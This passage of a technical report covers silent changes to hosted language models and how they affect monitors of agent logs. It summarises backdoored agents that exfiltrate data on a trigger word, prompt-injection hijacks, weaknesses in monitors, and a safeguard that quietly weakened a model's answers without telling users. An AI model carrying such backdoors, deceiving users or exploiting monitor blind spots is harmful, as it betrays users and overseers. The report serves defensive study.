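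This case is particularly relevant to detectors that read agents' logs, because the bug changed which tools the agent used while the model stayed the same. Tests can easily miss such a change. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. A customer who reran a fixed set of short tasks in fresh sessions would not have found the bug, because it appeared only after a long pause.

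The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. When Anthropic later ran broader evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't mention notifying users at the time in its account, so this change also appears to have been silent.

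Stella Laurenzo, a customer and a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, published an audit of Claude Code's behaviour in 6,852 session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). An audit of that size can reveal changes that a small test would miss, but a change in users' work could also cause them.

### Safety filters that weaken or replace an answer

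When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers openly passed app users' requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original documentation, in which Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would itself still answer requests about building the most advanced language models, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic said it might do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or making small additions to its weights.

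Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the protests that followed centred on a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities. Critics were reacting to that paragraph, not to tests that had exposed the hidden safeguard. The company apologised the day after the release and promised to make the safeguard visible. The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that these requests now trigger a fallback to an Opus model as well.

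According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, API customers instead get a refusal by default, which identifies the classifier responsible. A customer's log can therefore record the reason.

The hidden safeguard's existence was public, but nobody could tell which answers it had weakened. It came with the model, so it was not strictly an update, but the later switch to a visible fallback was, and Anthropic announced it. The filters have changed since then too, and Anthropic lists a revision of its biology classifier dated 6 August under the same model name.

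According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers intervene. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the stronger model or a weaker one under the same name. A test score is therefore hard to interpret, because it may combine answers from two models with refusals.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This average understates the effect on those organisations. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more than average, so the real share may have been much lower, though still well above 0.03%.

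### From incidents to measurements

| Change | Layer | Disclosure | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Routing | Silent | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour |
| Claude token errors, August 2025 | Serving software | Silent | No figure |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights, then hidden instructions | Partly disclosed | No figure |
| Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Announced | Slightly worse results in internal tests |
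| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Conversation history | Silent | No figure |
| Claude Code brevity, April 2026 | Hidden instructions | Apparently silent | 3% drop on one evaluation |
| Fable 5 hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Safety filters | Partly disclosed | About 0.03% of traffic, by estimate |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 | Routing | Announced, then withdrawn | None, as it never took effect |
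| Old V4 Flash names, September 2026 | Routing to a new model | Announced | 7.0 to 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | Weights | Announced | 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

The cases show that behaviour can change by all these routes, but not how often it does. A change usually enters the public record because many users complained or the provider chose to write about it, so changes that nobody noticed are missing. A company that publishes detailed postmortems may also look less reliable than one that publishes nothing. None of the accounts reports how a customer's safeguard performed during the change, so the effect on false alarms and missed attacks is unknown.

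Controlled comparisons avoid some of these problems by giving the same tasks to two versions of a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely discussed example, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now old. The versions also had dated names, so the study measured how behavior can change between versions, not how often providers switch versions silently.

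| Measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers identified correctly | 84% to 51% | 50% to 76% |
| Generated code that ran exactly as written | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Multi-step questions an agent answered correctly | 1% to 38% | 23% to 14% |
| Harmful questions answered after a jailbreak prompt | 78% to 31% | 100% to 96% |

The main objection was that a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers and reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tested composite numbers and found that neither version was working out the answer, since the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They also noted that the June version often put formatting marks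 around its code, which made even correct code fail the test.

The objection is right about ability, but people running agents still have reason to worry, because some of the agent failures in the study came from answers that the agent's software could not parse. The agent results also show that a new version can help one system and harm another, since the GPT-4 agent improved greatly while the GPT-3.5 agent got worse.

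In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) used language models to detect toxic comments and found that an API update could make an existing prompt less accurate and change which prompt design worked best. A language-model judge does a similar job and also depends on a prompt tuned for an earlier version. Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary software tests do not transfer well to systems built on language models, because correct answers can be hard to define, small changes in wording matter, and the same input can give different outputs.

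More recent measurements cover more models and include hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints with fixed test prompts. DeepSeek's benchmark scores measure performance on agentic tasks, not communication between agents, and Chishti and colleagues tested single prompts. None of these studies compares task success, tool calls and safety failures before and after changing the model version in a working multi-agent system.

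A company that kept its logs could make part of that comparison itself. If its agents used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in August 2025, it could run its old detector over the logs from before, during and after the published fault dates. It could not tell which calls had been misrouted, but stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers would identify some of the runs that the second fault corrupted.

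## Experiments on detectors when the underlying model differs

Researchers can deliberately change the model behind a group of agents and test how well a detector built for the old model works on the new one. Unlike with the incident reports, they know exactly when the model changed and which runs were harmful. The two clearest experiments had conflicting results. In one, detectors did no better than chance on a new model, while in the other, a detector performed almost as well as on the old model.

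### Six models and 36 pairs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an agent shows only when a trigger appears. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a detector that recognises backdoored agents on one model also recognises them on another. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1, and worked on 100 tasks in research, data analysis, coding and planning. Sanna recorded 1,198 runs, about 200 per model, half harmless and half backdoored.

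The backdoors took two forms. Sanna put three to five malicious examples into some agents' instructions, so that a word such as "confidential" led the agent to collect data files and put their contents in its answer. Other agents received altered tools that copied everything they read to a simulated outside address.

Sanna then reduced each run to 51 numbers in four groups.

| Group | Features | Examples | Features that vary strongly between models |
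|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 | Duration of steps, delays between them | 5 |
| Sequence | 15 | Repeated actions, loops, length of the run | 0 |
| Tool use | 12 | Number of different tools, files read | 1 |
| Data flow | 14 | Sizes of inputs and outputs | 2 |

For each of six models, Sanna trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 160 runs, then tested it on 40 other runs from the same model and 40 from each of the other five. This gave 36 pairs of training and test models. When the two models were the same, accuracy averaged 92.7%, ranging from 82% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Llama 4. When they differed, it averaged 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, since half the runs were harmful. The best of these 30 pairs, trained on GPT-OSS and tested on GPT-5.1, reached only 54.0%.

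To see which features differed most, Sanna calculated each feature's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation across the six models divided by its mean). For example, if five models took one second per step and the sixth took seven, the coefficient would be above 1. Sanna counted a feature as unstable if its coefficient was 0.8 or higher. Half of the timing features were unstable, compared with none of the sequence features.

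Timing varies because some models generate text faster than others or write more reasoning before they act. But Sanna reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various providers, so the timings also reflect differences in hardware, network delays and server load. Sanna acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate these from the models' own behaviour. The distinction matters less for the manufacturer, because a provider could change the same features by moving an unchanged model to faster chips.

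Sanna attributes most of the loss to the timing features, but reports no detector trained without them, which would have tested the explanation directly. The sequence features may be stable only because they hardly change at all, in which case they can't help to identify an attack. Two of them had a coefficient of zero, so their averages were identical on all six models.

The backdoors also left different traces on different models. The most useful feature for detection was a measure of data flow for GPT-5.1, the variety of tools for Claude and the duration of steps for Grok. Even these features were weak clues, because the average harmful run differed from the average harmless run by at most a third of a standard deviation. A detector that combines many weak clues from one model may therefore have few useful clues on another.

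Accuracy near 50% can mean that the detector no longer distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones at all. It can also mean that the detector still ranks them correctly, but every score is so far above or below the old threshold that it flags everything or nothing, as in the earlier example of shifted scores. In that case, a new threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. Sanna reports only accuracy for the 36 pairs, so the results don't show which explanation applies.

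The study probably also overstates how well the detectors work on their own models. Sanna checked that every backdoored run differed from the harmless average by more than one standard deviation on at least two features, and a careful attacker might leave fewer signs. Some figures are also puzzling. A single test of 40 runs cannot give an accuracy of 54.0%, because each run counts for 2.5 points. Such details cannot explain a fall as large as the one from 93% to 49%, but they make small differences between methods less reliable.

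### Telling the detector which model it is watching

Sanna's remedy, called model-aware detection, trains one classifier on runs from all six models and adds the model's identity as a 52nd feature. It reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the same pooled training without the identity feature, a difference of about two runs in 240. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training on runs from every model. Sanna also combined the six single-model detectors by vote, but this reached only 62.8%, presumably because five of the six had been trained on other models' runs.

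Both pooled classifiers were trained on runs from every model in the test, so the results show that one detector can cover six known models but not that it would work on a seventh. Sanna acknowledges that a new model has no protection until the team has collected enough runs from it.

The remedy would fail after a silent update because the identity label would stay the same. If the provider changed the weights behind the name GPT-5.1, the manufacturer would still log the model as "GPT-5.1", and the classifier would keep applying what it had learned from the old version. The label could also be wrong if the provider routed some requests to a different model. Sanna notes that the method assumes the user knows which model produced each run.

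False alarms would be a problem even without an update. In Sanna's example of 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them backdoored, the model-aware detector would catch 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions but also flag 703 harmless ones, so only about 12% of its alarms would be real.

### A detector that transferred

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result on a new model in *OpenClawBench*. They collected 31,264 runs of OpenClaw, an agent program that can use different models. The runs used six models on tasks from a public test of tool use. The researchers were looking for unreliable conduct, such as ignoring an error message or saving a change before resolving an ambiguity, rather than attacks. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled the runs, and its labels matched the final human verdict for 280 of the 300 runs sampled.

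Liu and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight language model, to classify each run as normal or as one of five kinds of anomaly. They then repeated the training without any runs from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and tested the detector on 455 runs from that model. Its F1 score was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included runs from gpt-oss-20b.

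The detector flagged 16.0% of these runs, the same share that was labeled anomalous. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it caught about 56 of the 73 anomalous runs and raised about 17 false alarms on the other 382. If two false alarms had been correct catches, its F1 score would have been 0.795, so the measured loss is very small.

Liu and colleagues held out only one model, gpt-oss-20b, and trained the detector without it only once. With all six models in training, the F1 score ranged from 0.633 on DeepSeek-R1 to 0.810 on a Qwen 3.6 model, and gpt-oss-20b was one of the easier cases. However, none of the other five models came from OpenAI, which makes the transfer more impressive.

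| | Sanna | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector reads | 51 numbers, including timings | The text of the agent's thoughts, actions and feedback |
| Training data for the transfer test | 160 runs from one model | Thousands of runs from five models |
| What it looks for | Backdoors that the researcher planted | Unreliable conduct in ordinary runs |
| Result when training included the model | 92.7% accuracy | F1 of 0.793 |
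| Result on a new model | 49.2% accuracy | F1 of 0.767 |

The difference between accuracy and F1 cannot explain why one detector failed and the other hardly changed. The choice of features probably matters. Liu and colleagues converted every log to a common format before detection, with the agent's thinking, its action and the resulting feedback at each step. They also standardised action descriptions where models used different names for the same thing. This removes some superficial differences between models, and the three parts of a step do not include durations. Gemma's earlier training on language may also have helped it recognise an ignored error in unfamiliar wording, whereas the random forest learned only from its 160 runs.

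Training variety is another likely reason. A detector trained on one model can rely on patterns specific to that model, while one trained on five has to use signs that work for all of them. Two experiments would help separate the explanations: training Sanna's classifier on five models and testing it on the sixth, and training Gemma on one model's runs and testing it on the other five. Neither paper reports such a test.

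The tasks also differ. An ignored error message may look much the same whichever model ignores it, whereas Sanna's backdoors showed up in different features on different models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled both the training and the test runs, so the good F1 score partly measures how well Gemma learned to imitate one labeller, which is a reason to discount it slightly.

A company whose agents have always used one hosted model has logs from only that model. In that respect, a detector trained on the manufacturer's logs would be more like Sanna's single-model detectors than like the detector that transferred.

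### How LumiMAS reacts to a changed application

*LumiMAS*, which flags runs that it reconstructs badly, uses three networks called autoencoders. Each learns to compress harmless runs into a short summary and rebuild them from it. Solomon and colleagues arranged them as follows:

1. It turns the log into two sequences. One has 35 numbers for each agent's turn, including durations, token counts, tool failures and output lengths. The other has 384 numbers for each model output, which a sentence encoder produces to represent the meaning of the text.
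2. Each sequence goes to its own autoencoder. Both are LSTMs, networks that read a sequence in order and carry information from earlier steps forward.
3. A third autoencoder takes the two summaries together and learns to reconstruct them.

The reconstruction error, which the detector compares with its threshold, is the average squared difference between the original numbers x and their reconstructions x′:

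error = (1/n) × Σ (x_k − x′_k)²

Because the formula squares each difference, one number that is off by four adds as much to the error as 16 numbers that are each off by one. A large change in a few features could therefore trigger an alarm even if all the others looked normal.

Several of the 35 features, such as the processing time per token, depend directly on the model and the provider's machines. Another feature counts the different model versions named in a run, but a silent update would not change this count.

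Solomon and colleagues used a trip planner with three agents to test what happens when an application changes but the detector does not. In one test they added a weather tool, and in another they reworded one agent's description while keeping its content.

| | Original application | Reworded description | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.890 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
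| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.555 |

With the new tool, the detector caught every harmful run only because it flagged almost every run. The reported precision of 0.502 would imply a false-positive rate of about 99%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The new description had little effect. If the test used the usual 100 harmless and 100 harmful runs, the detector made two more false alarms and missed five more harmful runs with the new description, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

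Neither test changed the underlying model, so the results apply to silent updates only by analogy. An update that made the agents use their tools differently might resemble the added weather tool, while one that only changed their phrasing might resemble the new description. Adding one tool is not a large change to an application, so the size of the edit was a poor guide to its effect.

Solomon and colleagues did run their agents on two underlying models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. But they fitted separate detectors for the two and do not report how the GPT-4o mini detector scored runs from o3-mini. The results therefore show what a team might get after retraining. For the combined detector, they were:

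| Failure | Accuracy, GPT-4o mini | Accuracy, o3-mini | False-positive rate, GPT-4o mini | False-positive rate, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 76.5% | 60.5% | 11.6% | 38.0% |
| Bias | 66.4% | 70.5% | 32.6% | 30.0% |
| Misinformation in the prompt | 82.3% | 84.5% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Poisoned memory | 47.7% | 73.0% | 65.4% | 35.2% |

Even when the detector was trained for o3-mini, hallucinations were much harder to detect than with GPT-4o mini, and poisoned memory was easier. The o3-mini runs were shorter, and Solomon and colleagues suggest that less text left fewer distinguishing patterns. Some of the differences may be noise, because the GPT-4o mini figures are averages over five training runs, while the o3-mini figures have no measure of spread. A team that retrained its detector after an update could still find that it worked worse or better than before.

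Training took 0.076 hours (less than five minutes) on a graphics processor and 1.133 hours on an ordinary processor. Collecting the harmless runs, about 2,000 of them, takes longer. With 1,000 purchases a month, the manufacturer would need two months to gather them from live use. Replaying old requests in a test system would be faster but, at eight model calls per purchase, would still require 16,000 calls.

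### Scoring agents by comparing them with each other

Detectors that analyse the message graph try to identify which agent has gone wrong, not just which run. One of them, G-Safeguard, learns from examples in which the malicious agents are labelled. According to *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a graph model classifies the agents, and the system then cuts the connections of those it classifies as malicious. The paper argues that labelled attacks are scarce and that a classifier trained on one kind of attack may miss another. A change of the underlying model could cause a similar problem if a hijacked agent no longer behaved like those in the training examples.

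Miao and colleagues' own system, BlindGuard, needs only normal runs for training. A sentence encoder turns each agent's response into a list of numbers. BlindGuard combines this list with a weighted sum of the neighbouring agents' lists and the average of all agents' lists, and a small network turns the result into a representation of the agent, z_i. To imitate attacks during training, Miao and colleagues add random noise to some agents' numbers. The network learns to give normal agents similar representations and to give the altered agents representations that differ from those.

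An agent's score is the negative of its average similarity to all N agents in the system, itself included:

score(i) = −(1/N) × Σ similarity(z_i, z_j)

Suppose the manufacturer's three agents normally have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. Each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its score is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or −0.93. If an attacker hijacks the executor and its similarity to the other two falls to 0.2, its score rises to −0.47. The planner's and researcher's scores rise only to −0.70, so the executor has clearly the highest score.

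This comparison could offer some protection against a silent update. If the update changed all three agents in the same way and left them equally similar, their scores would stay at −0.93. However, the network learned from the old model's responses and might not place the new ones close together. Real agents with different jobs might also be less alike than the agents in this example.

A gradual rollout could be worse than a complete update. If only the executor's requests went to the new version and its similarity to the other agents fell to 0.2, the healthy executor would get the same score as the hijacked one. BlindGuard might then cut it off and stop the purchase.

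Miao and colleagues claim that BlindGuard works across different attack types and communication patterns, and they tested it with three attacks on four arrangements of agents. These tests do not show whether it would still work after a silent update, which can change the agents while the attack and the arrangement stay the same. Good results on several underlying models would not show this either if the researchers had fitted a new detector for each model, as Solomon and colleagues did. Researchers would need to train a detector on one model and apply it, unchanged, to another.

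### Transfer from one benchmark to another

Experiments that test detectors on agents with a different underlying model seem to be rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' runs. Some included new tasks, tools, subject areas or kinds of anomaly, but the changes they list do not include a different underlying model for the agents. The review was not exhaustive, so it may have missed some such experiments.

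In their own experiments, Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. They measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a run, it avoids the ambiguity in Sanna's accuracy figures.

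None of the five detectors ranked the AgentDojo runs better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Detectors of the same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so a detector could learn to recognise these attacks. Changing the threshold could not have fixed the transferred detectors, because their scores no longer separated harmful from harmless runs.

AgentDrift's runs all came from a version of Llama 3.3 70B, while AgentDojo's came from five other models. Comparing the two benchmarks can't show whether the underlying model caused any difference in results, because the tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack also differed. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift.

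Abbasi and colleagues also found that some detectors did well because of how the data had been made. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector that read the text could score very well just by recognising them. A high score on the original benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will still work when the underlying model changes.

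In another experiment, the researchers hid the names of some tools at test time. One detector that reads the sequence of tool names flagged 4.5% of harmless runs with no names hidden and 73.7% with all of them hidden. The detector represented every hidden name with the same "unknown" symbol, which had not appeared in its training data. When the researchers replaced 20% of tool names with this symbol during training, the share of harmless runs flagged stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. This suggests that some failures after a change come from a correctable fault in the detector's design.

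Thresholds failed even without this fault. A detector that encodes the text of each step was trained on four subject areas and tested on a fifth. It still ranked runs well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 in every area. But with the threshold from training, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in medicine, coding and web tasks, and its recall fell from about 80% to 35% in banking and 62% in email.

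In the closest test to a silent update, Abbasi and colleagues ran the same published prompt on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The prompt, AlignmentCheck, has a model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on AgentDojo | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Hijacked AgentDojo runs flagged | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs flagged | 17.3% | 3.8% |
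| Hijacked AgentDrift runs flagged | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| Harmless AgentDrift runs flagged | 22.1% | 31.3% |

The judge was not fitted to either benchmark, and it ranked AgentDojo runs far better than the detectors trained on AgentDrift did. On AgentDojo, changing the judge's model barely affected its ranking of the runs but changed its false-positive rate more than fourfold. On AgentDrift, the same change moved the false-positive rate in the opposite direction. Ordinary randomness probably does not explain these shifts, since each model repeated its own verdict on about 97% of calls.

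For the manufacturer, a judge like this might still work well after a change in the agents' model, because it doesn't rely on a record of their past behaviour. But its false alarm rate could change sharply if the provider updated the judge's own model. Even if the judge ranks runs well, it may raise too many false alarms to be practical. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about nine in ten of the Llama version's alarms on AgentDojo would be false.

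### From a change of vendor to a silent update

Moving from one vendor's model to another is usually a larger change than a silent update. The new model may differ in its training, writing style, speed and use of tools, and it runs on different machines. A silent update often leaves much of this unchanged. These experiments show that detectors can be sensitive to a change of model, but they do not measure how much accuracy a detector would lose after an update. Sanna's study therefore does not show that the manufacturer's detector would lose 43 points of accuracy.

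The results also don't show that the loss shrinks steadily as models become more alike. Sanna suggests that the best transfer, from GPT-OSS to GPT-5.1, may reflect habits that two OpenAI models share. But its score of 54% is only four points above chance, and a guessing detector's score would vary by about eight points with 40 test runs. Two models from one company can also differ more than successive versions of the same model.

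Some silent changes could be as large as a change of vendor. The cross-model results would be more directly relevant if a provider sent requests for one model to another with a different architecture, as DeepSeek planned to do openly with V4 Pro. A small change to the serving software might affect only the timing features, and a detector that didn't use them might be unaffected.

Testing successive versions of one model would give a better estimate. A researcher could record agents on the old version, fit a detector, and then run the new version on the same tasks and attacks without changing the detector or its threshold. Reporting AUROC along with recall and the false-positive rate would show whether the detector could no longer recognise attacks or only needed a new threshold. Sanna has published the recorded runs and the code, so a researcher could start with those 100 tasks and add a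 newer version of any of the six models.

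## Detecting a changed model by sending fixed test prompts

A probe is a fixed prompt, like the manufacturer's saved purchase requests, that a customer sends to an endpoint repeatedly to see whether the answers change. An unchanged model can still give different answers to the same probe.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose the manufacturer asks its model to continue a paragraph, saves the 50-token answer, and repeats the request a week later. Models normally pick each token at random, favouring the likelier ones. If two runs of an unchanged model had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each token, the full answers would match only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). An alarm triggered by any difference would therefore go off almost every week, even if the model never changed.

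Customers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but answers can still vary because a server handles many customers' requests together and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the probabilities of its first output token fluctuated around an average.

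The customer therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. A typical test works like this:

1. Send each probe several times and save the answers.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Calculate a distance between the old and new sets.
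4. Shuffle all the answers together, deal them into two new sets at random, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
5. Report a change if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The shuffling shows how large a distance chance alone can produce. With one test a day, the 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 18 false alarms a year. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure distance and what they require from the provider.

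### Comparing whole texts

Gao and colleagues compare complete answers. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token, which they call a Hamming kernel. The distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is then:

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

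Suppose two old answers share 12 tokens on average, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer share only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. With an unchanged model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance about 0. Counting partial matches is important because a small sample may contain no identical answers.

In the main experiments, 25 prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with about ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open-weight models, meaning it typically detected the change in about three out of four trials. (A watermark slightly skews word choice so that software can later recognise the text.) The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

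Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples, and the Wikipedia prompts revealed the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Training on one subject seems to change a model's answers on others too, so probes may not need to resemble the customer's own work.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by more than a different model's answers would have. This shows that hosted versions can differ from published weights, but not that any endpoint changed during the study. If the manufacturer's hosted model has no published weights, its earlier answers can serve as the reference.

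Some other methods need a copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test called RUT, which draws one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local reference model, then checks how the API's tokens rank in the local model's probabilities. The test can't be used on many closed models because the reference model has to supply those probabilities.

### Reading the probabilities directly

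Some APIs return not only the chosen token but also the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest candidates. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a method called log-probability tracking. They send "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. If a candidate is missing from one response, they give it the lowest value in that response. The test statistic is the average change across the n candidates:

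S = (1/n) × Σ |old average for token i − new average for token i|

If an update lowers one token's probability from 50% to 40%, its log-probability falls from −0.69 to −0.92. A customer who can see log-probabilities could detect this drop from a handful of responses if the serving noise were small. With only the chosen tokens, the customer would need nearly 400 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

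The drawback is limited access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned them, including those for all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series.

### Looking for near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, B3IT, that achieves similar sensitivity from the text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probability.

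The arithmetic is easiest to see with two tokens. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher by d and the temperature is T, its probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises the logit of one by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of that token rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change reliably would take roughly 300,000 answers. At temperature 0.001, the probability rises to 99.995%. Ten answers are enough there, because an exact tie would produce the same token ten times in a row only 0.2% of the time.

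Low temperature makes a change easier to detect only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If one token leads by a full point, the model picks it almost every time at temperature 0.001, both before and after a shift of 0.01. The theory in the B3IT paper gives the same result for small changes in a model's weights. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal grows without limit when the top tokens are tied (for almost every direction of change in the weights) and vanishes when a single token leads.

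Serving noise removes much of the advantage of testing at temperature zero. If the gap between the two logits also varied randomly between requests, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.01 would raise the favoured token's share only to about 58%. The customer would then need about 300 answers to detect the shift, still a thousand times fewer than at temperature 1. A provider that fixes the temperature at 1 removes the advantage altogether.

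But noise also makes near-ties easier to find. Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, which in theory should almost never occur, and attribute them to rounding and to variation between requests. Many endpoints behaved differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, possibly because the serving software treats zero as a special case.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then records 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Each later check collects three new answers per input and measures how much the proportion of each answer has changed from the reference.

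Using five inputs reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a model change. If the model has not changed and is equally likely to give either of two answers to an input, three responses will match a quarter of the time, so a match on one input is weak evidence of a change. The chance of a match on all five is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

The manufacturer would have to search for its own border inputs, because those found for one model are little more likely than other prompts to work on another. After a real change to the model, many of the manufacturer's border inputs would probably stop working, and it would have to search again.

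### Testing resold access and tool choices

Some companies, known as relays, resell access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay could charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so counting the answers can help identify the model.

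The test collects 50 answers to each prompt and compares them with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test gives each prompt a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the two distributions were the same. The five values are then combined so that one very small value counts heavily:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan(π × (0.5 − p_j)), and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

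If one prompt gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005. A simple average would be 0.4 and would hide the evidence.

The experiments covered every pairing of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four claimed models examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so a daily audit would cost roughly $1 to $18 a year, plus up to $0.96 for the stored answers. The experiments tested swaps between models, not small changes to one model.

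Changes in settings alone could also make an endpoint fail when it was still serving the correct model. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in JSON, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the larger changes, which included giving it a persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, passing at least 69% of audits after minor changes.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by testing which tool a model chooses. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, in random order and with descriptions of similar length. With 20 such tasks and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. It also distinguished all nine OpenAI models they tried through the official API.

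When system prompts were added to five unchanged models, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' text comparison and 53% for RUT.

Whether those count as false alarms depends on what the customer wants to know. Someone checking a reseller's honesty cares which model is running. For the manufacturer, a new hidden instruction is a real change because it can alter what the agents write and do. A tool-choice test is closer to the agents' work than a test of the answer to "x", but it might miss an instruction to write shorter messages, and shorter messages could still interfere with a detector that counts tokens.

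### Laboratory results on small changes

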